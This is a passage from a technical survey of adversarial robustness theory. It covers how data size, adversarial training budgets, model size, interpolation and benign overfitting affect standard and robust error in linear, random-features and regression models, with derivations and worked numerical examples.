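Carmon and colleagues also added 500,000 unlabelled web pictures to the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and adding 100,000 pictures gave about half of that gain. These figures are from 2019, and a stronger attack could lower any of them.

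In one control, they used the same 500,000 pictures with ordinary training instead of adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images reached 96.4%, but robust accuracy was zero. In the worked Gaussian example, plain averaging becomes robust once it has enough data, but an image network evidently needs more than data. A shortage of examples therefore cannot be the only reason that ordinary networks are easy to attack.

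### When more data widens the gap on clean inputs

More data can also widen the gap in performance on clean inputs between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies this gap for linear classifiers, measuring performance by the linear loss $-y\,w\cdot x$. The size of every weight is capped at $W$, the adversarial training is against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the noise is independent across coordinates.

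Let $a_j$ be the average of $y$ times coordinate $j$ over the training set, and suppose that $\mu_j$ is positive. Ordinary training gives the coordinate a weight of $W$ with the sign of $a_j$. Adversarial training maximises $w_ja_j-\varepsilon|w_j|$, so it chooses the same weight if $|a_j|>\varepsilon$ and zero otherwise. The expected gap in loss from this coordinate is therefore

$$W\mu_j\big(\Pr[0<a_j<\varepsilon]-\Pr[-\varepsilon<a_j<0]\big).$$

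With few examples $a_j$ is so uncertain that the two probabilities are almost equal. The gap is small because neither classifier has learned much. As $n$ grows, $a_j$ settles near $\mu_j$. What happens next depends on the budget:

- If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than every positive $\mu_j$, the gap first widens and later closes. With $\mu_j=1$, $\sigma=2$, $W=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it is 0.01 after one example, peaks at 0.12 near the fourteenth, and is below 0.01 after a hundred.
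- If $\varepsilon$ is larger than every $\mu_j$, each additional example widens the gap. With $\varepsilon=1.5$ in the same problem, it grows from 0.09 towards 1.

(The published limit in the second case is twice as large. A gap of that size would require the adversarially trained weight to be $-W$, but zero gives a better value of the training objective.)

Neither case conflicts with the results on robust error. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds every $\mu_j$, no classifier has a robust error below one half. With more data, the adversarially trained model then learns to ignore every coordinate, because none is useful against this attacker. It loses clean performance without bringing its robust error below one half. The linear loss also exaggerates the harm, since halving all the weights worsens the loss without changing any classification.

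*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies the clean loss of the adversarially trained model itself, in the same setting. They report that this loss always falls with more data if the budget is well below every $\mu_j$, and eventually rises if the budget is at least as large as every $\mu_j$. For budgets slightly below the class means, with $\mu_j/\sigma_j$ equal in all coordinates, they prove that the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added.

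The middle case does not occur when the training problem is solved exactly. The expected clean score from coordinate $j$ is $W\mu_j(\Pr[a_j>\varepsilon]-\Pr[a_j<-\varepsilon])$. If $\mu_j>\varepsilon$, every new example raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the clean loss can only fall. Reversing the weights of the coordinates with $|a_j|<\varepsilon$, instead of setting them to zero, produces the published rise and also doubles the limit of Chen and colleagues. With the exact solution, the clean loss still eventually rises for budgets above every $\mu_j$.

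Min and colleagues also prove that more data can hurt when performance is measured by the error rate. In their example, each of many columns in the plane contains a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$. The classifier chooses a boundary height for each column, and a tie-breaking rule sets it to zero in columns without data, which classifies both points correctly. If $\varepsilon$ is more than $2\mu$, protecting a positive training example means lowering the boundary so far that the negative point in that column is misclassified. Each column that receives its first training example therefore has one of its two clean points misclassified, and the clean error rises from zero towards 50%. As in the linear case, the budget is so large that no classifier could protect both classes. The harm also depends on a default boundary that was correct before any data arrived.

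## Adversarial training when data and dimension grow together

People rarely train classifiers with the averaging rule. They usually choose the weights that minimise a loss on the training examples, or on perturbed versions of those examples if they want the classifier to be robust. Unlike the averaging rule, this method gives no closed-form formula for the weights, but the classifier's standard and robust errors still become predictable when the number of examples and the dimension are both large.

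### The proportional limit

In the proportional limit, $n$ and $d$ go to infinity while $n/d$ approaches a fixed number $\delta$. From here on, $\delta$ means this ratio rather than a perturbation. The length of $\mu$ and the noise $\sigma$ stay fixed. Both equal 1 in the examples below, so the best possible standard accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%.

When $d$ is fixed and $n$ grows, a sensible learner eventually finds the right direction, but in the proportional limit it never does. The averaging rule's estimate of $\mu$ has an error of length $\sigma/\sqrt\delta$ however large $n$ and $d$ become. The rule's standard accuracy tends to $\Phi(\sqrt{\delta/(1+\delta)})$, which is 76.0% with one example per coordinate ($\delta=1$).

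The attack budget needs rescaling too. If $\mu$ has length 1 and spreads over all coordinates, a typical entry is about $1/\sqrt d$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a fixed budget would cancel every entry once $d$ was large enough. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi therefore set $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0\|\mu\|_p$ in their theorems, with $\varepsilon_0$ fixed. For $\ell_\infty$ they use $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0/\sqrt d$ instead, because they draw the entries of $\mu$ from a Gaussian and the largest entry slowly outgrows the typical one.

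### The attacker becomes a penalty

Ordinary training minimises the average of $\ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)$, where $\ell$ is a convex, decreasing loss such as the hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)$. Adversarial training minimises the same average after an attacker has perturbed every example to make its loss as large as possible. Because $\ell$ is decreasing, the worst perturbation is again the one that lowers the margin $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, and the training problem becomes

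$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_q\big).$$

The problem no longer requires a search over perturbations, and it is still convex. The dual norm acts as a penalty on the weights, but because it is inside the loss, it has little effect on examples with a large margin and its full effect on examples near the boundary.

### From d weights to a few numbers

For isotropic noise, the robust error of the trained classifier depends on $w$ only through $w\cdot\mu$, $\|w\|_2$ and $\|w\|_q$. We can find these three numbers without finding $w$ by using the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi developed in 2015 from an inequality that Gordon proved in 1988.

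1. Treat the margin $v_i$ of each training example as a variable, and use a multiplier $u_i$ to force it to equal $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$. The noise now enters the problem only through the product $u^\top Zw$, where $Z$ is an $n\times d$ matrix of independent Gaussians.
2. Split $w$ into a part along $\mu$ and a perpendicular part $w_\perp$. The theorem lets us replace $u^\top Zw_\perp$ by $\|w_\perp\|_2\,g\cdot u+\|u\|_2\,h\cdot w_\perp$, where $g$ and $h$ are random vectors with $n$ and $d$ entries. If the lengths and angles in the solution of this easier problem settle on fixed values, those of the original solution settle on the same values.
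3. Maximise over $u$. Each training example now starts with a random margin from the same distribution as a test example's, with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. Training may then change the $n$ margins, but only by a root-mean-square amount of at most $\sqrt{d/n}\,\|w_\perp\|_2$.
4. Replace sums over many coordinates or examples by their averages, which leaves an optimisation over a few scalars.

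Step 3 quantifies overfitting. Training can increase the margins of the training examples without increasing those of new ones, and the possible size of this effect grows with $d/n$. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's final problem has three scalars for $\ell_2$ attacks and more for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because training must then also balance the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$ against its Euclidean length.

### When the training data can be separated with a margin

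Training behaves differently depending on whether some $w$ classifies every training example correctly even under attack. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi call the data robustly separable if such a $w$ exists. They prove that the data is almost certainly robustly separable when $\delta$ is below a threshold $\delta_*$, and almost certainly not when $\delta$ is above it.

For $\ell_2$ attacks we can read the threshold off step 3. Let $w$ have length 1 and let $\rho$ be the cosine of its angle with $\mu$. A training margin starts out as $\rho+g$, with $g$ a standard Gaussian, and must exceed $\varepsilon_0$. The mean squared change this requires is $\mathbb E[(\varepsilon_0-\rho+g)_+^2]$, where the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The mean squared change available is $(1-\rho^2)/\delta$. Hence

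$$\delta_*=\max_\rho\ \frac{1-\rho^2}{\mathbb E\big[(\varepsilon_0-\rho+g)_+^2\big]}.$$

| Budget $\varepsilon_0$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $\delta_*$ (examples per coordinate) | 3.70 | 2.12 | 1.51 | 0.72 |

Without an attacker, a linear classifier can fit every label with up to 3.7 examples per coordinate. If $\mu$ were zero and the labels were coin tosses, the limit would be 2. An attack budget of 0.5 lowers the limit for the original problem to 1.51, because the classifier must now classify each example correctly with a margin.

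The loss has a finite minimiser above the threshold but not below it, where making $w$ longer always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent below the threshold, the length of $w$ grows without limit, but its direction converges to the one with the largest margin.

### Training budgets on each side of the threshold

The table gives solutions of these scalar equations for the hinge loss with two examples per coordinate. The attacker has the same budget at test time as in training. The threshold is $\varepsilon_0=0.33$ for $\ell_2$ attacks and about 0.44 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

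| Budget $\varepsilon_0$ | Standard accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Standard accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 0.3 | 71.8% | 60.9% | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 75.5% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 78.8% | 42.0% | 74.7% | 55.6% |
| 1.5 | no classifier | no classifier | 72.2% | 51.2% |

(The same $\varepsilon_0$ means different things in the two norms, so the columns are comparable in shape but not row by row.)

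Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi predicted curves with the same shapes. They checked the predictions by running gradient descent in 400 dimensions, and the averages over 100 runs lay almost exactly on the curves.

While the data is robustly separable, an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ does not affect the trained classifier's direction. For weights of length 1, the penalty lowers every training margin by $\varepsilon$, so the same direction still maximizes the smallest margin. Standard accuracy stays at 71.8%, and robust accuracy falls only because the test-time attack gets stronger.

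Past the threshold, training with an $\ell_2$ budget makes the classifier better on clean inputs. The trained weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, $w\propto\sum_i a_iy_ix_i$, and an example gets a large $a_i$ if it is hard to classify under attack. The maximum-margin classifier gives positive weight only to the examples with the smallest margin. A larger budget makes more examples hard and spreads the weight more evenly. Suppose we define the effective share of examples as

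$$s=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The scalar equations then give a standard accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{\delta s/(1+\delta s)})$, the same as averaging a share $s$ of the examples would give. In the table, $s$ is 25% in the separable range, 46% at a budget of 0.5 and 88% at a budget of 1. It reaches 100% at a budget of 1.22, where the trained classifier points in the same direction as the averaging rule and has a standard accuracy of 79.3%. Beyond this budget, the penalty outweighs any possible gain in margin, so the best choice is $w=0$.

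Here, $\ell_2$ adversarial training helps by undoing part of the overfitting, but simple averaging does this better. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, averaging has a robust accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 57.6% for adversarial training at the same budget and 69.1% for the best possible classifier. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also find that averaging is more robust than adversarial training under $\ell_2$ attacks.

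An $\ell_\infty$ budget also sets small weights to zero, because its penalty is the $\ell_1$ norm. In the table, 76% of the weights are nonzero at a budget of 0.5, 46% at 1 and 24% at 1.5. Almost every coordinate in this example carries some signal, so dropping coordinates lowers standard accuracy. Below the threshold this is the main effect, and standard accuracy falls from 71.8% to 71.5%. Above the threshold, the benefit of weighting examples more evenly is larger at first, and standard accuracy rises to nearly 75%. As the budget grows further, the loss of coordinates becomes the larger effect and standard accuracy falls again. Robust accuracy drops to 60.1% at the threshold and recovers slightly to 60.7% at a budget of 0.5 before declining.

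Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, averaging has higher robust accuracy than adversarial training at a budget of 0.5 (66.2% against 60.7%), but lower at a budget of 1 (50.7% against 55.6%). Under $\ell_1$ attacks, averaging fails completely in the limit. The attacker can put the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight, and with noisy weights that maximum keeps growing relative to the typical weight, whereas adversarial training limits it.

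### Different budgets for training and testing

The perturbation budget used in training can differ from the attacker's. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, apply the min-max theorem with separate budgets for training and testing. They also allow correlated noise and add a ridge penalty, a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ outside the loss. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, their reduced problem has eight scalars.

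They find that the best $\ell_\infty$ training budget is typically larger than the attack, and that it shrinks as data becomes plentiful. In the example above, against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon_0=0.5$, training at 0.5 gives a robust accuracy of 60.7%, training at 1 gives 65.6%, and training at 2 gives 63.4%. The best classifier would reach 74.1%. In their experiments with $\ell_2$ attacks, raising the training budget always helped. A trainer who matches the budget to the attack can therefore lose several points of robust accuracy, so the model's size does not explain all of the shortfall from the best classifier.

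With unlimited data the choice of $\ell_2$ budget stops mattering. Taheri and colleagues prove this for isotropic noise, a mean of length 1 and the exponential loss $e^{-t}$. For a Gaussian margin the average loss works out as

$$\exp\big(\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\|w\|_2-w\cdot\mu+\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\big),$$

and its minimiser is $w=(1-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})\,\mu$ whenever $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}<1$. The budget changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, so the classifier reaches the Bayes-optimal robust error whatever budget it trained with. Even ordinary training gets there. All of the excess robust error at finite $\delta$ in this setting is therefore sample-limited vulnerability.

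For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the same calculation gives the mean soft-thresholded at the training budget. This is the robust optimum only when the training budget equals the attacker's. At an attack budget of 0.5, a mismatch lowers robust accuracy modestly. Ordinary training with unlimited data reaches 72.6%, compared with 74.1% for matched adversarial training.

Taheri and colleagues also repeated some simulations with noise that takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$, and the predictions derived for Gaussian noise still matched the results. They conjecture that the formulas hold for a much wider class of light-tailed distributions. If so, the exact distribution of the noise matters less than how the signal spreads over the coordinates.

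### Robust and non-robust features

Real inputs contain several kinds of feature, some easier for an attacker to destroy than others. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) represents these differences by grouping coordinates into blocks whose members share the same variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack. The inputs form one Gaussian cloud instead of two, and the label is a noisy function of a linear score. The paper allows $\ell_2$ attacks and stretched versions of them. It derives the limiting errors by analysing a message-passing algorithm, an iterative method whose average behaviour in high dimension is described exactly by a few equations.

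They call a feature useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed attack. In their experiments, the usefulness of the features mostly determines the clean error that remains with plentiful data, while robustness mostly determines the rest of the robust error, which they call the boundary error.

With only one kind of feature, the effect of adversarial training vanishes as $n/d$ grows. Tanner and colleagues prove that for any training budget, both the clean and the robust error differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times $d/n$. This resembles the large-sample result of Taheri and colleagues, and for a similar reason. When all coordinates are alike, the attack provides no reason to prefer one direction to another.

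When the data has both robust and non-robust features, the choice of defence has a lasting effect. The trainer can apply most of a fixed perturbation budget to either kind. Protecting the non-robust features more makes the classifier rely more on the robust ones, which raises clean error and lowers boundary error. Whether their sum rises or falls depends on the attacker's budget. Perturbing all features equally worked well, because the same perturbation does more damage to features with small variance and so automatically makes the classifier rely on them less. Tanner and colleagues report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

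Adversarial training can defend against some attacks without lowering clean accuracy. If the attacker mostly perturbs directions that are unrelated to the label, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error and leaves robust error equal to clean error. But when the label depends on the perturbed directions, defending against the attack lowers clean accuracy, and the trainer has to search for the best budget. The same tradeoff appeared in the two-Gaussian model with unequal noise.

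Tuning a ridge penalty does not reproduce the effect of adversarial training. Tanner and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest clean error for each training budget, and the resulting errors still differed between budgets.

### Following training step by step

The results so far describe the outcome of training, while *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) describes how the weights evolve during training. It studies stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, under $\ell_2$ attacks on a mixture of two Gaussians. Each step uses a new example, so after $td$ steps the learner has seen $t$ examples per coordinate, and $t$ corresponds to $\delta$.

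Sabelli proves that as $d$ grows, the adversarial loss follows a fixed curve given by a system of ordinary differential equations, with random deviations that shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. The theory covers both logistic regression and least squares, and the two classes may have different covariances if they share the same principal directions.

The equations for classification are too bulky to interpret directly, so the explicit results concern a simpler problem, least-squares prediction of a number from a single Gaussian cloud. There, adversarial training acts almost like ordinary training with a step size and a ridge penalty that keep changing. Write $e$ for the current root-mean-square prediction error and $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$. Adversarial training multiplies the step size by $1+c\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2/e$ and adds a ridge penalty of strength

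$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2+c\,\varepsilon\,e/\|w\|_2}{1+c\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2/e}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\|w\|_2=e$, the steps are 40% longer and the penalty is 0.46. When the weights are small relative to the error, the penalty is strong and limits their growth. As the error shrinks relative to the weights, the penalty weakens and the steps get longer. If the ratio of error to weights stabilizes, training converges to the solution of a ridge regression with the final value of $\lambda$. The predictor's coefficients are almost the same as in ordinary regression along directions where the inputs vary much more than $\lambda$, and close to zero along directions where they vary much less.

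The step size also needs more care than in ordinary training. In least squares without label noise, any constant step size below a known limit brings the weights steadily closer to the solution, because every example's error vanishes there. Under attack, the errors do not vanish at the best weights, since the attacker can still shift each prediction by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so each new example continues to move the weights. Sabelli shows that the largest step size that still brings the weights closer to the optimum shrinks to zero as they approach it, so no constant step size guarantees steady progress. If the step-size schedule is badly chosen, the robust error measured after training may therefore depend on the schedule as well as on the data and the model.

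### Two ways to double d/n

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's plots show both accuracies falling steadily as their measure of overparameterisation, $1/\delta=d/n$, rises. Neither they nor Taheri and colleagues find double descent, in which error peaks near the point where a model can just fit its training data and then falls again as the model grows. This looks like evidence that larger models are easier to attack.

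But $d$ counts both the coordinates and the weights of a linear classifier, and the curves hold $\|\mu\|_2$ fixed, so any added coordinates must share the same total signal. The averaging rule makes the consequence easy to compute. For unit noise, its robust accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|_2^2+d/n}}-\varepsilon\right).$$

With $\|\mu\|_2=1$, $d/n=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, robust accuracy is 58.2%. If $d$ doubles and the new coordinates are pure noise, it falls to 53.1%, and halving the number of examples has the same effect. If the new coordinates are as informative as the old ones, $\|\mu\|_2^2$ also doubles and robust accuracy rises to 69.1%. All three changes double $d/n$, and the number of weights alone does not determine whether robust accuracy rises or falls.

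The training method also affects accuracy. With two examples per coordinate and no attack budget in training, minimising the hinge loss gives a standard accuracy of 71.8%, while averaging gives 79.3%, although both classifiers have the same number of weights and are trained on the same data. The theorems cover a linear score and one convex training problem at a time. They therefore don't show the effect of adding parameters to a model while its inputs, its data and the attacker stay the same, which requires a random-features model to study.

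## How adding parameters changes robustness

Adding random functions to the fixed first layer of a random-features model enlarges it without changing the inputs, the $n$ training examples or the attacker. Hassani and Javanmard calculate how the model's robustness depends on the number of these functions, $N$. They study regression, in which the model predicts a number, so their results do not directly apply to classifying a mixture of two Gaussians.

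### Changing N while d stays fixed

The inputs form a single Gaussian cloud, and the target is a linear function plus noise:

$$y=\beta\cdot x+\xi,\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),\quad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2),\quad \|\beta\|_2=1.$$

The network predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^N\theta_l\,\phi(w_l\cdot x),\qquad \phi(z)=\max(z,0)-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where the $w_l$ are random unit vectors and training adjusts only the $\theta_l$. An attacker moves each input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\varepsilon$, and the network pays the squared difference between its new prediction and the original $y$. The average of this penalty on fresh inputs is the adversarial risk. Training minimises the same worst-case penalty on the $n$ examples.

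Squared error penalises every shift in the output, whereas classification error changes only when the predicted label flips. An attacker can shift the output of even the true function $\beta\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon$, so without label noise its risk under attack is $\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=1$ this equals the risk of predicting zero for every input, so attacks with $\varepsilon \ge 1$ are severe in this problem.

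The calculation again takes $n$, $d$ and $N$ to infinity at fixed ratios. An attack pushes very few of the features across the kink in $\phi$, so the network behaves almost linearly around each input and the worst error is close to

$$|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2.$$

The gradient has nearly the same length at almost every input. Replacing each feature with half of $w_l\cdot x$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.30 then leaves the limiting risk unchanged. The resulting problem is linear, and the convex Gaussian min-max theorem reduces it to five scalars. Simulations with 100 coordinates and 300 examples closely match the predictions.

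One term in the resulting formula is the share of the signal's variance that $N$ features cannot reproduce even with unlimited data and no attacker. With three examples per coordinate, this share is 79% at $N/n=0.1$, 14% at $N/n=1$ and 1% at $N/n=10$. A larger network can therefore represent the target better, so if it is less robust, the cause must be the weights that training picks from $n$ examples.

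### The most robust size

The table describes the curves for three examples per coordinate.

| Label noise $\tau^2$ | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Adversarial risk as $N/n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 0 | Peaks at $N/n=1$, lowest for very large networks |
| 0.5 | Small, up to 0.05 | Lowest at a finite $N/n$, then rises |
| 0 | Small, up to 0.5 | Lowest at a finite $N/n$ above 1, then rises |
| Every level they plot | 1 or more | Rises to a peak beyond $N/n=1$, then falls, but stays above the risk of predicting zero |

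The row with a near-zero attack shows ordinary double descent. Under a weak attack and no label noise, some overparameterisation still helps, but past a certain size, adding parameters makes the network less robust.

The best network size also depends on the amount of data. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, Hassani and Javanmard show a case in which adversarial risk rises with $N/n$ over the whole plotted range once there are 100 or more examples per coordinate. In another, the best $N/n$ is below 1 once there are ten or more examples per coordinate. These "underparameterised" networks can still be large. With 1,000 examples per coordinate, $N/n=0.1$ means 100 features per coordinate, which can already reproduce 99.6% of the signal, so further features add little.

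For large budgets, the trained networks do worse than predicting zero because their training data is limited. A network can always predict zero by setting its weights to zero, so with unlimited data, adversarial training would never do worse than that and could sometimes do better. At $\varepsilon=1$ without label noise, for example, predicting half the true value has a risk of 0.90, compared with 1 for predicting zero. With limited data, the networks find weights that withstand attacks on the training examples but not on new inputs.

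### Interpolation hurts even without label noise

One possible reason larger models are easy to attack is that they interpolate, meaning they fit every training label exactly. We can test this by adding a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the mean squared training error and varying $\lambda$, which changes how closely a model fits its data without changing anything else. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every label.

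Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, apply this to linear regression. Their labels are exactly $\beta\cdot x$, and their attacker may move inputs only at right angles to $\beta$, so the correct answer never changes. Let $a$ be the error of the learned weights along $\beta$, and $b$ the length of their component perpendicular to it. The adversarial risk is

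$$a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2+2\varepsilon b\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi\,(a^2+b^2)}.$$

The two errors count equally when there is no attacker, but the perpendicular error matters more when there is one. The table gives the values from their limiting formulas for four coordinates per example and $\varepsilon=0.4$.

| Predictor | $a^2$ | $b^2$ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
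| Ridge, $\lambda=3.5$ | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The interpolator has the lowest standard risk, but under attack it does worse than predicting zero. It is the projection of $\beta$ onto the span of the training inputs. Because those inputs point in random directions, the projection has a component perpendicular to $\beta$ that is unrelated to the target. The ridge penalty shrinks this component faster than the useful one. Donhauser and colleagues find that the best penalty grows with $d/n$.

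They report the same pattern for adversarially trained logistic regression under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and for small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 3s, where stopping training early raised robust accuracy. In the linear models $N=d$, so these results don't isolate the effect of parameter count. But they do show that interpolation can reduce robustness even when the labels are perfect, though the reduction is modest in this example.

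### Fitting noise in directions that clean inputs barely use

When labels are noisy, adding parameters can make a model much less robust without this showing up in an ordinary test. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts new inputs almost as well as possible.

Suppose $y=x_1+\xi$, where $x_1$ has variance 1 and the label noise has variance $\tau^2=0.25$. Each input also has a million weak coordinates that are unrelated to $y$, each with variance $10^{-6}$, so their total variance $T$ is 1. Given 1,000 examples, the minimum-norm interpolator puts a weight of almost 1 on $x_1$ and uses the weak coordinates to absorb the label noise. There are so many of them that their values in any two training examples are nearly orthogonal, so absorbing the noise in one label hardly affects the prediction for another example. The weights on the weak coordinates have a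 squared length of about

$$\frac{n\tau^2}{T}=1000\times0.25=250.$$

On a fresh input, these weights multiply tiny random values and add only 0.00025 to the squared error, out of a total excess error of about 0.0005. But an attacker who moves the input by 0.1, which is 7% of its typical length, can shift the prediction by 1.58 while changing the true function's value by 0.1.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that benign overfitting in linear regression typically comes with poor adversarial robustness. Unless the label noise is very small, the interpolator's standard excess risk goes to zero as $n$ grows, while its adversarial risk divided by $\varepsilon^2$ goes to infinity. They prove a similar result for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is so wide that training hardly changes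 its weights.

They attribute the harm to label noise rather than to fitting the training data. Without label noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is a projection of the true weights, so its norm can't exceed theirs and its sensitivity stays bounded. This is consistent with the modest harm in the noiseless example of Donhauser and colleagues.

The expression $n\tau^2/T$ does not contain the number of weak coordinates. If each new coordinate adds its own variance, $T$ grows and the interpolator becomes less sensitive to $\ell_2$ attacks. If we instead divide the same total variance among four million coordinates, the interpolator's sensitivity to these attacks doesn't change.

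For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the number does matter, because the relevant length is then the sum of the absolute weights. With a million weak coordinates this sum is about 12,600, and dividing the variance among four million doubles it. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give a convenient way to see the difference. For any linear predictor $w$, the adversarial risk is between one and two times

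$$\text{standard risk}+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_q^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm. Adding features beyond the interpolation point lowers the minimum-norm solution's $\ell_2$ norm but not its $\ell_1$ norm. In one of their simulations, each added feature in this range therefore made the model more accurate and more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks, but less robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

A falling $\ell_2$ norm is not always good news. When all coordinates have unit variance and the true weights have length 1, the interpolator's squared norm is about

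$$\frac nd+\frac{\tau^2}{d/n-1}.$$

The noise term is very large when $d$ is just above $n$, which produces a double-descent peak in adversarial risk as well. With $\tau^2=0.5$, the noise term falls from 5 at $d/n=1.1$ to 0.06 at $d/n=10$. But the model at $d/n=10$ is hard to attack because it predicts almost none of the signal: its squared error in predicting the signal is 0.96, compared with 1 for predicting zero.

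Ridge regression can greatly reduce the vulnerability in the example with a million weak coordinates. A penalty of $\lambda=0.03$ cuts the attacker's shift from 1.58 to 0.11 and raises the excess error only from 0.0005 to 0.0011. This works because all the signal is in one strong coordinate. Hao and Zhang prove that when the true weights extend into the weak directions, and neither the weights nor the variances fall off too quickly, no ridge penalty makes both the standard and adversarial risks small.

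### Spikes at the training points

These results concern particular linear estimators. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that no interpolating method avoids the problem in a broad class of settings. They consider every method that fits the training labels to within some tolerance, whatever its form or size, when the inputs spread over a $d$-dimensional unit cube.

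Interpolation is harmless on clean inputs because a method can take a good smooth estimate and add a very narrow spike at each training point, reaching up or down to the noisy label. A fresh input almost never lands on a spike, but an attacker can move it onto one. The extra risk therefore depends on how often a training point lies within the attacker's reach. For target functions with bounded slope, the best possible adversarial risk is of order

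$$\varepsilon^2+n^{-2/(2+d)}$$

without interpolation, and near-exact fitting adds a term of order $n\varepsilon^d$ as long as that quantity is small. Once the attacker can typically reach at least one training point, the risk no longer goes to zero as $n$ grows. With still larger budgets it grows without limit, and predicting zero everywhere is better. If the tolerance exceeds a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\ln n}$, the extra cost disappears, but so loose a fit leaves almost all the noise unfitted.

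The simulation used a one-dimensional problem with 80 training points and label noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fit to the labels | No attack | $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths over noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, with spikes | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial, singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
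| Minimum-norm two-layer network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first two methods differ only at the training points themselves, so their clean errors are identical. Under attack, the spikes triple the error.

At a fixed perturbation budget, more data increases the robust error of near-exact interpolators, because every noisy example adds a spike. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Higher dimension reduces the error because the points are further apart.

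They conclude that deep networks that nearly interpolate cannot be optimally robust, but the theorem is weaker evidence about photographs than this suggests. With $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, the critical budget is of order $n^{-1/d}$. For 50,000 examples and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, that is 0.00002 in one dimension, 0.34 in ten and 0.996 in 3,072, which is nearly the whole brightness range. Unless photographs effectively vary in only a few dimensions, an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can't change a typical new photograph enough to match a training one. A network could still have steep regions elsewhere, but this argument doesn't show that it does.

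### The law of robustness

A different line of work reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that robust models have to be large. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the maximum rate at which a model's output can change with its input. An $\ell_2$ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by at most $L\varepsilon$.

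They scale the inputs to a typical length of 1 and assume that the distribution is isoperimetric, meaning that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within about $L/\sqrt d$ of its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres qualify, as do mixtures of such distributions. With high probability, every model in an $N$-parameter family that fits noisy labels to well below the noise level then has

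$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}},$$

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. To fit the labels at all, a model needs about $n$ parameters. To fit them with a constant $L$, it needs about $nd$.

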